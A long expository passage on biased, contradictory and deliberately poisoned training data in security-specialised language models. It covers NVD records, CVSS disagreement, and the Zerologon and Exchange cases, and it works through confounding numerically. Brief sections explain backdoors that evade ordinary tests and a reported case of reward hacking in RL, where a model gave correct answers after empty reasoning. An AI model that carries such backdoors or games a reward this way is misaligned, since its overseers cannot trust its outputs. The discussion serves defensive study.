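# Poisoned and contradictory training data in cybersecurity language models

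## Threat corpora, fine-tuning and the two senses of poisoning

A security-specialised language model is a general model that a developer has trained further on a threat corpus, a body of text about software flaws and attacks that includes vulnerability entries, advisories, incident reports and exploit code. Security teams use such models for cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which means finding out who attacks, how, and through which weaknesses, in order to decide what to defend first. The extra training teaches the model the vocabulary and facts of the field, but the model also picks up the corpus's faults. Some of these are accidental, but an attacker may have planted others.

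Suppose a hospital's security team uses a specialised model to predict whether attackers will exploit a new flaw in its mail server within the next month. The model rates exploitation "very likely". It then rates a flaw in the hospital's billing software "unlikely" to be exploited, though that flaw is equally severe and equally easy to reach from the internet. The ratings differ mostly because journalists and researchers have written about the mail server for twenty years, usually because somebody was attacking it, while almost nobody has written about the billing software. Coverage is some evidence of risk, since popular software attracts both journalists and attackers. But this makes popularity a confounder (a common cause of both the articles and the attacks), and a model that relies on coverage will fail once attackers turn to something few people write about.

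That case is invented, but similar failures occur in real models. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested general and specialised models on threat-intelligence tasks and sorted the failures into three classes. In spurious correlation, a model relies on features that merely occur together. For example, it treats Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool that all kinds of attackers use, as the mark of one particular group. In contradictory knowledge, the sources disagree and the model's answers become unstable. In constrained generalisation, the model performs poorly on attacks unlike the familiar ones. Spurious correlations and contradictions both start in the sources.

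### The records

A CVE is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is the flaw in the Log4j logging library known as Log4Shell. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE entries and adds details to many of them, such as the affected products and the type of weakness. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of programming mistakes. Meng and colleagues put the number of vulnerabilities reported in 2024 at more than 40,000, with average growth of 25% a year, which largely explains why teams want a machine to read them.

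Two scores often accompany a CVE, and people confuse them. CVSS rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, but doesn't measure how likely attackers are to exploit it. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that they will do so within 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It includes only flaws for which the agency has evidence of real attacks. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that it hasn't been exploited, because attacks can go unnoticed.

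Other records describe attackers and their tools. ATT&CK, from the non-profit MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use, such as reading passwords out of a computer's memory. An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a technical trace of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain or the hash of a file. IoCs go out of date quickly. For example, an IP address that a criminal rented in March may belong to a legitimate business by June. A proof of concept (PoC) is code or instructions meant to show that a vulnerability can be exploited, though some published PoCs do not work.

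The entries are less tidy than this suggests. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, give one as an example of high-quality training text. It describes CVE-2016-6335, an information leak in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. It has "No summary provided" in place of a summary, and under affected software it lists three Debian packages followed by an unknown package in an unknown ecosystem. The entry dates from April 2017 and was last modified in September 2024.

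### From crawl to corpus

The model those researchers were building, Foundation-Sec-8B, is an example of how such a system is made. Foundation AI, a group at the network company Cisco, released it in April 2025. The group began with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and started a crawler on a set of security websites. The crawler followed links only from pages that looked relevant. Custom scrapers fetched known good sources that a general crawler handles badly. Together they collected more than 4 TiB of raw data, of which Kassianik and colleagues kept just under 25 GiB of clean text, about 0.6%.

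They first filtered documents by topic. A list of about 800 security terms let through too many unrelated documents, so they trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had labelled as related or unrelated to security. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924 on held-out documents (F1 combines the share of selected documents that were relevant with the share of relevant documents that were selected; 1 is perfect). To judge further filters, they had a frontier model label 1,000 random documents for relevance and textual quality. Some of the filters discarded pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases, and the group left most of the rule-based filters out of the final pipeline.

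The group then removed duplicate paragraphs using a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether a run of words has appeared before. They also removed personal information and repeated good text on attackers' techniques to give it more weight. The result was 5.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, give 8 billion for the same base model.

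Kassianik and colleagues describe no step in this sequence that checks whether a document is true. The relevance classifier will pass a false advisory about as readily as a correct one, since both are about security. Deduplication removes copies, but not ten bloggers' rewordings of the same press release. It also keeps both of two advisories that contradict each other. These gaps don't show that Cisco was unusually careless, because nobody knows an efficient way to check billions of tokens of security claims against the world, whereas topic and style are easy to score.

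Kassianik and colleagues decided against starting from FineWeb, a large cleaned collection of web text, because its English-language filter would remove terse material such as CVE descriptions. *RedSage* (2026) did start from FineWeb. It used a classifier to pick out about 125 million candidate documents, reduced them to about 13 million (11.7 billion tokens) through deduplication and further cuts, and added 0.7 billion tokens from trusted security sources. If Kassianik and colleagues are right about the filter, a corpus that begins with FineWeb will contain few bare records and a lot of prose about them, unless the developer puts the records back. The difference between the mail server and the billing software is widest in prose.

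Even a developer who takes the records straight from the source gets little text from them. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a very small Spanish-language security model with a corpus of 170 million tokens. Its 87,998 NVD records supply about 11.4 million of those tokens, or around 7%, at 130 tokens each. The rest includes conversation, blog feeds, tool documentation and translated material. Among the translations are 2,385 entries from ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits, and each translation could introduce further errors.

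### What training rewards

With the corpus ready, the developer carries on with the kind of training that produced the general model, now on security text. This is continued pretraining. The model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The standard loss for a passage of *T* tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

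Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and *x*ₜ is the actual token at position *t* in the passage. The loss is low when the model gives that token a high probability. Training adjusts the weights batch by batch to lower the loss.

So the formula rewards a model for predicting what people write, and true statements count only in proportion to how often people write them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the corpus holds 100 passages about the mail server's flaws, of which 80 go on to report an attack and 20 report a quiet patch. Attackers actually exploit only one in ten of the flaws, but people rarely write about the other nine. A model that gives "attack" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 at that point in the text (in natural logarithms). A model that gives it 0.1, the true rate, has a loss of 1.86. Training reduces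 the loss, so it will move the second model's probability away from the true rate and towards 0.8.

Continued pretraining does add useful knowledge. Kassianik and colleagues report that Foundation-Sec-8B reached an accuracy of 0.720 on a test that asks for the CWE type behind a CVE description, compared with 0.630 for the Llama model it was trained from. It scored 2.4 points lower than the Llama model on a broad test of general knowledge and slightly lower on SecBench, another security test.

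The model this stage produces completes text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer fine-tunes it on pairs of questions and answers, a step called instruction tuning. The loss is the same, though developers usually count it only over the tokens of the answer. A typical question describes CVE-2015-10011, a fault in how a piece of software writes its logs, and asks for the weakness type; the right answer is CWE-117. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, followed this step with preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the better of two candidate answers. Their training questions were largely synthetic, and they mention verifying them automatically.

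Weerawardhena and colleagues also hold that fine-tuning should not be used to teach new security knowledge, because earlier work had linked new facts at that stage with more hallucination. If their model works as they intend, its facts come mainly from pretraining, and so do its factual errors. Fine-tuning on clean questions and answers would then do little to correct errors learned from poor crawled data.

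To make the group's 2026 successor, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on about two million synthetic examples, which they generated with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than a quarter of the examples concerned security. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote five responses to each prompt and a program marked each response right or wrong. The program checked only the final answer, so the model at first learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, and Yang and colleagues had to add a penalty for that. If the answer key comes from a vulnerability database that lists the wrong weakness type, this kind of training rewards the wrong answer.

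### Weights and retrieval

The text discussed so far shapes the model's weights during training. Text can also influence an answer when the question is asked. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, leaving the weights unchanged.

A wrong sentence can do damage whether a model retrieves it or is trained on it, but the repairs have little in common. If a retrieved advisory is wrong, the team can look up which document the system used, delete or correct it, and ask again. A falsehood learned in training is harder to trace, because thousands of passages may have contributed to it and they can't be looked up in the weights. The developer has to find and fix those passages in the corpus and then retrain the model, or try to edit the weights directly.

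A static model also goes out of date, while a retrieval system with a live feed would serve amended entries. Entries can change long after publication, and the MediaWiki entry was still being changed seven years later. According to its model card, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025) is static and its training data ends on 10 April 2025. Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning* came out on 28 January 2026 with the same cutoff, so its newest training data was already more than nine months old. Foundation AI recommends adding current feeds and retrieval to both models, and warns that they cannot verify the accuracy of their own output.

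A model that uses retrieval still relies on its weights to interpret what it retrieves. Meng and colleagues describe models that reach faulty attributions by amplifying irrelevant co-occurrences in retrieved evidence. It is also hard to tell how much retrieval helps. Kassianik and colleagues list Google's SecGemini, which has access to live threat intelligence, at 0.861 on the same weakness-type test where their own model scored 0.720. But the two systems use different base models, and Google supplied its own figure, so the gap does not measure the effect of retrieval alone.

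### Poisoning with and without a poisoner

In the strict sense, poisoning requires an adversary. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat data poisoning as one way an attacker can break a system's availability or integrity. They classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the scheme applies only when there is an attacker. They also exclude flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". Their index lists poisoning separately from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will later read.

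*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) draws nearly the same boundary. It defines a fine-tuning attack as an attacker's manipulation of the data, weight updates, add-on modules or training interface that makes the model depart from expected safety boundaries. It excludes attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved content, because those don't change the weights. This definition fits security forecasting a little awkwardly. A model that has learned to call a dangerous flaw harmless has not refused too little or too much, but planting that belief still seems to be an attack.

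In the wide sense, a confounded or contradictory corpus poisons a model whenever it teaches the model something false, regardless of who wrote it or why. The failures that Meng and colleagues trace to the threat landscape itself are the natural argument for this usage in cybersecurity. Another good argument is that the loss function is computed from tokens and probabilities and has no term for motive. If an honest blogger and a saboteur publish the same false sentence in the same context, training on either changes the weights by the same amount. Li and colleagues themselves report that purely benign fine-tuning samples can compromise the safety training of an instruction-tuned model. In practice, nobody may know whether a fault was deliberate. A harmless address on a list of malicious ones may be a typing error or the work of someone who wanted it blocked.

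Still, the strict usage is better, because intent changes where the faults lie and what removes them. Honest errors follow the habits of the people who write the records, so they cluster around famous products, old entries and hurried advisories. With enough data, an analyst can find the pattern and correct for it. An attacker puts faults where they help the attack. One option is a backdoor, which Li and colleagues define as making the model misbehave when the input meets a certain condition and behave normally otherwise. As the attacker intends, such a model will pass an ordinary test.

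Deliberate poisoning and accidental error also need different defences. Comparing several sources works well against independent mistakes but badly against an adversary who can set up several sources. Tracing each document to a trustworthy publisher keeps out many planted documents, but not an honest mistake in the NVD. Planted text, unlike a typing error, can also be written to evade a filter that the adversary has studied. A developer who calls every bad record "poisoning" may choose the wrong defence, or test for one fault and conclude that the other is absent.

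Deliberate poisoning means that an adversary inserted or altered training data to change a model's behaviour, while unintentional contamination means that the data misleads but nobody planted it. Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" for test questions that leak into training data. Weerawardhena and colleagues found this kind in Primus-Reasoning, a public security dataset built from tasks in a standard benchmark. Between 75% and 92% of the benchmark's weakness-type questions had a match in the dataset, depending on the detection method. A model trained on it could score well on those questions and still be wrong about a new vulnerability.

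Some material has features of both contamination and poisoning. A state hacking group may leave false clues in its malware so that analysts blame another country. A fraudster may publish a fake exploit to infect the researchers who run it. Both intend to deceive people, and a developer who later crawls the analysts' reports or the fake code brings the deception into the training data. Under the definition above, this is contamination, because nobody was trying to change a model. It still resembles poisoning in one respect, because a skilled deceiver designed it to pass an expert's inspection and it will probably pass a relevance filter too.

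## How threat records come to be biased and contradictory

Several parties write or change a vulnerability record before it enters a training corpus. Typically a researcher finds a flaw and tells the vendor. The vendor, or another organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers (a CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA), then publishes a short record. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the NVD takes in that record within about an hour. In a step called enrichment, NVD analysts may then add details such as a severity score. Scanner makers, journalists and bloggers rework the result, and a crawler collects whatever versions it finds. Even if everyone involved is honest, the corpus will still contain conflicting claims.

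Two claims contradict each other only if they are about the same thing at the same time, and many apparent conflicts in a threat corpus don't meet that condition. The corpus needs dates when an advisory was right in March but wrong by June, and it needs each source's definitions when two sources use a word or a scale differently. Someone has to find out which source is wrong only when neither dates nor definitions explain the conflict.

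Even counts of vulnerabilities can seem to conflict. In May 2026 the Office of Inspector General projected that the year's total would pass 60,000. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) put the count at more than 67,000 by 18 September, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, put it above 100,000 by 18 November. These figures are compatible because their dates differ, but the last increase is oddly large. The figures imply about 260 records a day for the first 261 days of the year and about 540 a day for the next 61. Either the pace of disclosure doubled that autumn or the two counts include different things, such as withdrawn identifiers.

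Percentages are worse because writers often omit the baseline. NIST (2026) announced that it enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, describes the same total as a 130% increase. Both can be right because NIST compares 2025 with its best earlier year, while Bos compares it with 2024, when enrichment nearly stopped for months. jericho.blog's *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (2026) complains that the NVD's totals also shifted significantly because of how its dashboard displayed them. The Office of Inspector General found that two of the dashboard's fields were inaccurate from at least March to July 2025.

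### The enrichment backlog

NVD analysts generally kept up with new records until February 2024, when NIST's contract for enrichment lapsed. NIST awarded a new one in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Office of Inspector General later calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, and the analysts had never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. Foundation-Sec-8B's training data ends in April 2025, during this period.

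On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add information to every record in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026), it still prioritises flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", which includes operating systems, browsers, identity systems and backup tools. Other records stay in the database without NIST's additions, although anyone can email NIST to request that information.

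Bos counted 13,441 CVEs published in the first two months of the new policy, leaving out rejected ones. NIST had analysed 6,759 of them, about half, and had not scheduled 5,099 (38%) for enrichment. The remaining 1,583 had priority but were still waiting. NIST had given its own severity assessment to 2,645 of the 13,441, about a fifth. The analysis comes with an advertisement for a commercial enrichment service, so its publisher has a reason to look for gaps, but anyone can repeat the count from public data.

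The delays are harder to measure, because Bos's median time to analysis covers only records that NIST has finished. The median falls from more than ten days for January 2026 to under two days for June, but this may exaggerate the improvement. A June record that will eventually take a month was still waiting when Bos did the count, so the June figure leaves it out.

Two official statements about exploited flaws can similarly be mistaken for a contradiction. NIST states that its backlog contains no flaws from CISA's catalogue, because it has always given them priority. The Office of Inspector General examined 226 flaws that joined the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025 and that NIST had not yet analysed. It judged enrichment late for 34% of them, counting anything beyond one weekday as late. Both statements can be true because NIST can clear these flaws from its backlog even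 if it enriches some of them late.

Longer-term remedies were still at the planning stage in the second half of 2026. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST wanted to modernise the database for AI-powered vulnerability research. In September, according to SC Media, CISA published a framework for improving the CVE programme. The content of the records is one of four concerns it addresses.

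### Versions and severity

Defenders need to know which versions of a product are vulnerable, but sources often disagree. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports*, built a program that extracts product names and version numbers from free text. They ran it on 78,296 CVE identifiers and 70,569 outside reports spanning twenty years. Only 59.82% of the CVE summaries and reports strictly matched the NVD entry, and the mismatch grew over time.

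The 40% of texts that fail a strict match aren't necessarily wrong. A strict match requires a report to name exactly the same versions as the NVD entry. Suppose a researcher tests only version 2.1 and reports that it is vulnerable, while the NVD lists 2.0 to 2.3. Both sources can be right, because the researcher made no claim about the other versions. The sources contradict each other only if one states or clearly implies that a version is safe and the other lists it as vulnerable. Dong and colleagues did confirm errors in the NVD, which listed some unaffected versions and left out some vulnerable ones. The omissions are more dangerous, since a defender who doesn't find their version on the list may leave it unpatched.

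A single record can also become contradictory. NIST used to re-analyse every enriched record after any later modification. Under the 2026 policy, it does so only when it knows of a change that materially affects the enrichment. If a vendor extends the range of vulnerable versions in the description and NIST doesn't notice, the product list beside it will still give the old range. NIST's status label "Modified After Enrichment" would alert developers to such records, but only if they keep it when turning records into training text.

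Severity scores vary even when assessors have the same rules and public information. A CVSS score comes from a vector, a string that records the assessor's answers to a list of questions. Version 3.1 has eight basic questions, including whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do something, such as open a file. The Office of Inspector General divided a random sample of 72 vulnerabilities among three of its cybersecurity specialists so that two people scored each one. They were able to analyse 69, and the two specialists produced the same vector for only 8 of those, or 12%. The office also tried an AI model and found a similar level of inconsistency.

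The test is strict because a single different choice counts as a failure. If two assessors independently agreed on each of eight questions 76.4% of the time, they would produce identical vectors only 12% of the time (0.764⁸ ≈ 0.12). Different vectors can also produce the same score. NIST replied that its own analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks their scores. The 12% figure is therefore not an error rate for the NVD, but it suggests that competent people who apply the standard without such training will often disagree.

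The same person may also score a vulnerability differently at different times. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 of them to rate vulnerabilities from the first survey again. Of these, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. Differences in definition or employer can't explain that. A developer who wants a stable label would have to average over several assessors or train on a range of scores, since a single score depends partly on when the assessor chose it.

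Other disagreements arise because assessors have different information. NVD analysts see only public information, while a vendor may score its own product using facts it hasn't published. Vendors also have their own rating scales, and Meng and colleagues list the mismatch between those and CVSS as one cause of contradictory knowledge. In both cases, it helps to record the scorer and the scale with each score.

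In April 2026 NIST stopped routinely adding its own severity score to records that the CNA had already scored. As of August 2025, nearly 80% of the CVE programme's participants included scores in their submissions. NIST officials had defended the second score by saying that submitters may be biased, but the Office of Inspector General received no evidence of this and estimated that scoring less would free about $800,000 over two years. The saving may well be worth it, but the second score was also the obvious way to notice a vendor that underrates its own flaws. Corpora built from newer records will contain fewer disagreements about severity even if assessors disagree as often as before, because fewer records will have two scores.

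### Zerologon

On 11 August 2020 Microsoft published an advisory and a patch for CVE-2020-1472, later known as Zerologon. The flaw was in Netlogon, the protocol that computers on a Windows network use to prove their identity to a domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, but rated it "Exploitation Less Likely" on a separate scale. The CVSS score measured severity and the other rating estimated the likelihood of attack, so the two were compatible even though they looked strange together.

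In September the Dutch security company Secura, where Tom Tervoort had found the flaw, published the details. Netlogon's encryption needed a random starting value and Microsoft had fixed it at all zeros. As a result, for about one session key in 256, a message of zeros encrypts to zeros. An attacker who knows no password can therefore send zeros as proof of identity and keep trying, since each attempt produces a new key and Netlogon didn't limit the attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

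$$1 - \left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{n}$$

The attacker's chance of getting in is 63% after 256 attempts and more than 99.9% after 2,000. Once in, the attacker could set the domain controller's own password to blank and take control of the network.

Working exploit code appeared within days. On Friday 18 September 2020, CISA ordered federal agencies to install the update by the end of Monday, and by 24 September Microsoft was reporting real attacks. On 11 August, Microsoft had rated exploitation less likely. That forecast may have been reasonable at the time, but by late September it was useless as a guide, and any article that had repeated it without a later correction was misleading. A crawler will collect that article along with the warnings. Attaching the date and source to the rating fixes this, because it remains true that Microsoft gave that rating on that date.

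Even the word "patched" was ambiguous without a date. The August update protected connections from Windows machines, but Microsoft didn't block insecure connections from other devices by default until 9 February 2021.

Attributions can also become outdated. Meng and colleagues describe a model that blamed a group called Silence for the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer product, because of a downloader named Truebot. Later evidence pointed only to the Cl0p gang. When human annotators sorted the study's model failures by cause, they linked 14.0% to outdated evidence and 22.3% to conflicting reports, and one failure could have several causes. These figures are shares of the models' wrong answers and don't measure how many threat records are outdated or in conflict.

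### The 2021 Exchange attacks

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency updates for Exchange, its mail server, to fix four flaws that a group it called Hafnium was already exploiting. The attackers used one flaw, CVE-2021-26855, to get past Exchange's login, and another to write a file of their choice to the server. Often that file was a web shell, a small script that lets an attacker run commands on the server through a browser. The updates fixed the flaws but did not remove web shells already on the server.

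Microsoft warned that patching would not remove an attacker who was already inside. On 3 March CISA ordered federal agencies to look for signs of compromise as well as to update. Many web shells survived into April, when the FBI deleted them from hundreds of computers in the United States with a court's authorisation. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April and said that the FBI had not patched the servers or removed anything else the attackers might have left. Some servers therefore still had a web shell after being updated, and others still lacked the update after the FBI had deleted their web shells.

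According to Meng and colleagues, some advisories claimed that the patches fully mitigated the threat, while others warned that web shells persisted after patching. In their test, this conflict led a retrieval system built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, to wrongly treat the fix as complete.

Whether those advisories contradict each other depends on what "mitigated" means. If it means that no new attacker can get in through the four flaws, both are right. But the advisories that use the word to mean a patched server is safe are wrong about every server the attackers had already reached. Choosing the newer or more official advisory wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. A developer has to separate the claim that the update blocks the flaws from the claim that it removes an existing intrusion, which is false.

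### Names and formats

Microsoft has since renamed Hafnium to Silk Typhoon. Other companies use their own names, and they have reason to, because each company groups attacks by what it sees on its own customers' networks. One company's group may be half of another's, or overlap with two of the other company's groups.

On 2 June 2025 Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike announced that they were matching their lists of attacker names. CrowdStrike said they had already reconciled names for more than 80 attackers, agreeing, for example, that Microsoft's Volt Typhoon is CrowdStrike's Vanguard Panda. Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 were also to contribute. The companies produced a translation table, but each kept its own names, and they said they were not trying to create a single standard. The table works well where two names cover the same group, but where the groups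 only overlap, a developer who replaces one name with the other throughout a corpus will make some true sentences false.

Malware families can also have several names. PlugX and Korplug, for example, are the same family. Only 4.1% of the failures that Meng and colleagues annotated involved naming conflicts. They argue that naming matters less for identifying an attacker because the infrastructure and behaviour still connect the cases. That seems right for a system that is given those connections, but a model that learned about PlugX from one set of articles and Korplug from another may never learn that they are the same family.

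Differences in format also cause problems. The NVD describes affected products using Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme that lets a scanner match a flaw to the software on a machine. The Office of Inspector General found that even large vendors struggle to write these descriptions to NIST's standard, so NVD analysts often have to redo them. CISA produced its own CPE entries for a while but stopped in December 2024, partly because of the time they took. A sentence in a PDF report such as "all recent versions are affected" has no fixed meaning, so a program that merges it with a CPE entry has to assign it a meaning that may be wrong.

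Another difficulty was that, until 2025, the NVD's software could not record which organisation had supplied a piece of enrichment. NIST therefore refused to import CISA's data, because it would have looked like the work of NVD analysts. The Office of Inspector General criticised the delay, and the criticism is fair given that defenders were waiting for records. But NIST's reason was sound for anyone building a corpus, since nobody can separate two sources once they appear under one name.

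### Copies that look like confirmation

NIST reported in April 2026 that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The same figure appears in Help Net Security, in Bos and, by way of CISA's framework, in SC Media. These three probably got it from NIST, so a reader who sees it in all four places might feel fairly sure of it on the strength of one measurement.

Suppose a report on a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. One report makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of its answer. A second, independent report that agrees makes them 16 to 1, and a third makes them 64 to 1. If the second and third reporters copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. A developer needs to know where each writer got the claim to tell these cases apart, and threat reports often don't make this clear.

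Copying can also make a claim firmer than its source. NIST wrote that it would move unenriched records from before March 2026 into an unscheduled category and would consider enriching them "as resources allow". Help Net Security reported that NIST will not enrich records from before that date, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline. The difference may be small in practice, but two outlets now agree on the firmer version. NIST's own wording changed too. The text that Help Net Security quoted on 16 April labels low-priority records "Not Scheduled", while the version NIST updated on 17 April uses a longer label that begins "Lowest Priority".

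Official sources can share an origin too. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, and the Office of Inspector General found at least 21,000 instances in which CISA and NIST had duplicated each other's work on a vulnerability, which it considered a waste of about $200,000. Assessors disagree often enough that a second opinion could justify the expense, but the two agencies used the same contractor and had access to the same public information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessors.

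### Uneven coverage

Even a corpus without contradictions can be lopsided. The 2026 priorities for enrichment are sensible for a team with limited time, but they make how complete a record is depend on the kind of product and on whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. The hospital's mail server in the earlier example is likely to get a full record, if only because federal agencies run the same software. The billing software gets one only if a federal agency uses it, attackers have already exploited the flaw, or someone writes to NIST and an analyst finds the time. A blank product list therefore reflects NIST's priorities, and a developer should bear that in mind when filling it in or discarding the record.

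Threat feeds, the lists of IoCs that companies sell or give away, can overlap very little. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors and found almost no overlap between them, or with four large open feeds. Even for 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. This means that each vendor sees a small part of what the attackers do, and a corpus built from one vendor's reports will reproduce that vendor's view. The gaps are not contradictions, because a vendor that leaves an address off its list hasn't claimed that the address is harmless. Adding the other vendor's reports would fill some of the gaps, but accepting only indicators found in both would discard nearly all of the data.

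Language narrows the material further. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 192 papers on extracting threat information from reports, news, social media and hacker forums, but included only papers written in English. That is normal for a survey, but it would miss methods published only in Chinese or Russian. Meng and colleagues name training on a limited range of languages and regions as one cause of failure on unfamiliar attacks. Translation adds text in the missing languages, as the Spanish corpus of *VectraYX-Nano* did with its ExploitDB entries, but a translated archive covers the same products and attacks as the original. To correct the skew, a developer would need reports by people who investigated different incidents.

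## How confounded data teaches a model false predictors

Training rewards a model only for giving the right answer a high probability, so the model gives some weight to any feature that helps predict the answer in the training set, even one unrelated to why attackers choose a target.

### A thousand vulnerabilities

In an invented set of 1,000 vulnerabilities, 200 are in popular products. Attackers exploit 20% of these, and 80% get heavy coverage in the press and on blogs. The other 800 are in obscure products. Attackers exploit 1% of these, and 10% get heavy coverage. Within each group, coverage is independent of exploitation. The table gives expected numbers, so some are fractions.

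| Group | Flaws | Exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, heavily reported | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| Popular, little reported | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Obscure, heavily reported | 80 | 0.8 | 1% |
| Obscure, little reported | 720 | 7.2 | 1% |

Pooling the two kinds of product gives

$$\frac{32+0.8}{160+80}=\frac{32.8}{240}\approx 13.7\%,\qquad \frac{8+7.2}{40+720}=\frac{15.2}{760}=2.0\%$$

Heavy reporting now seems to multiply the risk by almost seven, although it makes no difference within either group. The whole effect comes from popularity, the confounder.

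If a model's only input is the volume of reporting, and it fits these data as well as possible, it will predict a 13.7% chance of exploitation for every heavily reported flaw. For a heavily reported flaw in an obscure product, the true rate is 1%, so the forecast is nearly 14 times too high. For a little-reported flaw in a popular product, the same model predicts 2.0% when the true rate is 20%. The second error is probably more harmful, because a team that believes the forecast may leave the flaw unpatched.

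The training process gets there in small steps. In a simple model with one weight per feature (a logistic regression), the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on feature *j* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)\,x_{ij}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability for flaw *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if attackers exploited it and 0 otherwise, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the flaw has the feature. Training moves the weight against the slope. If the model starts by giving every flaw the overall rate of 4.8%, it expects 11.5 exploited flaws among the 240 heavily reported ones, but the data contain 32.8. The slope is (11.5 − 32.8)/1,000, or about −0.021, so the weight on reporting goes up. The last layer of a language model works in much the same way, except that earlier layers compute the features and nobody has named them.

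Relying on reporting lowers the average loss from 0.193 to 0.170. If product popularity is also an input, the loss can fall to 0.145, and reporting becomes useless. A model that assigns a 20% chance of exploitation to flaws in popular products and 1% to flaws in obscure ones already predicts exactly 32.8 exploited flaws among the heavily reported ones, so the slope for reporting is zero. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) derives the same result for linear models, where non-causal features get no weight on average if the features share a common cause.

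That result fails when the model has only imperfect information about the real cause. In the same analysis, non-causal features then regain some weight. This applies to NVD entries, which don't state how popular a product is, so a model has to infer popularity from names and context. Suppose it gets this wrong for one flaw in five, at random. Of the flaws it then places in obscure products, 96 are heavily reported, and 32 of those are really in popular products. Attackers exploit 7.3% of the 96, compared with 1.3% of the little-reported flaws placed in obscure products, so the best available forecast will again use reporting.

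A small fine-tuning set makes the problem worse because it contains few cases in which the false cue appears without the true cause, or the reverse. In the example, those cases are the 80 heavily reported obscure flaws and the 40 little-reported popular ones. A random sample of 50 flaws has about four of the first kind and two of the second, and there's a 64% chance (0.8²) that attackers exploited neither of those two popular flaws. A model could treat coverage and popularity as the same thing and still fit the sample almost as well.

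Small training sets also produce correlations that don't exist outside the data. With ten records, a yes-or-no feature that appears at random half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching every label. Texts have thousands of such features, including words, dates and bits of layout. Among 10,000 of them, about ten would match every label by chance. With 30 records, the chance for each feature drops below one in a billion.

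More data doesn't help if the way examples are selected creates the link between coverage and exploitation. A developer might take exploited examples from well-known incident reports and unexploited ones at random from the NVD. Nearly all the exploited flaws would then have heavy coverage and few of the others would, however many she collected. A dataset restricted to popular products would avoid this problem, because popularity would be constant and coverage wouldn't help the model predict exploitation. The model would still be wrong about obscure products, because its training data would reflect only the 20% exploitation rate of popular ones.

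### Co-mentions, shared tools and attack stages

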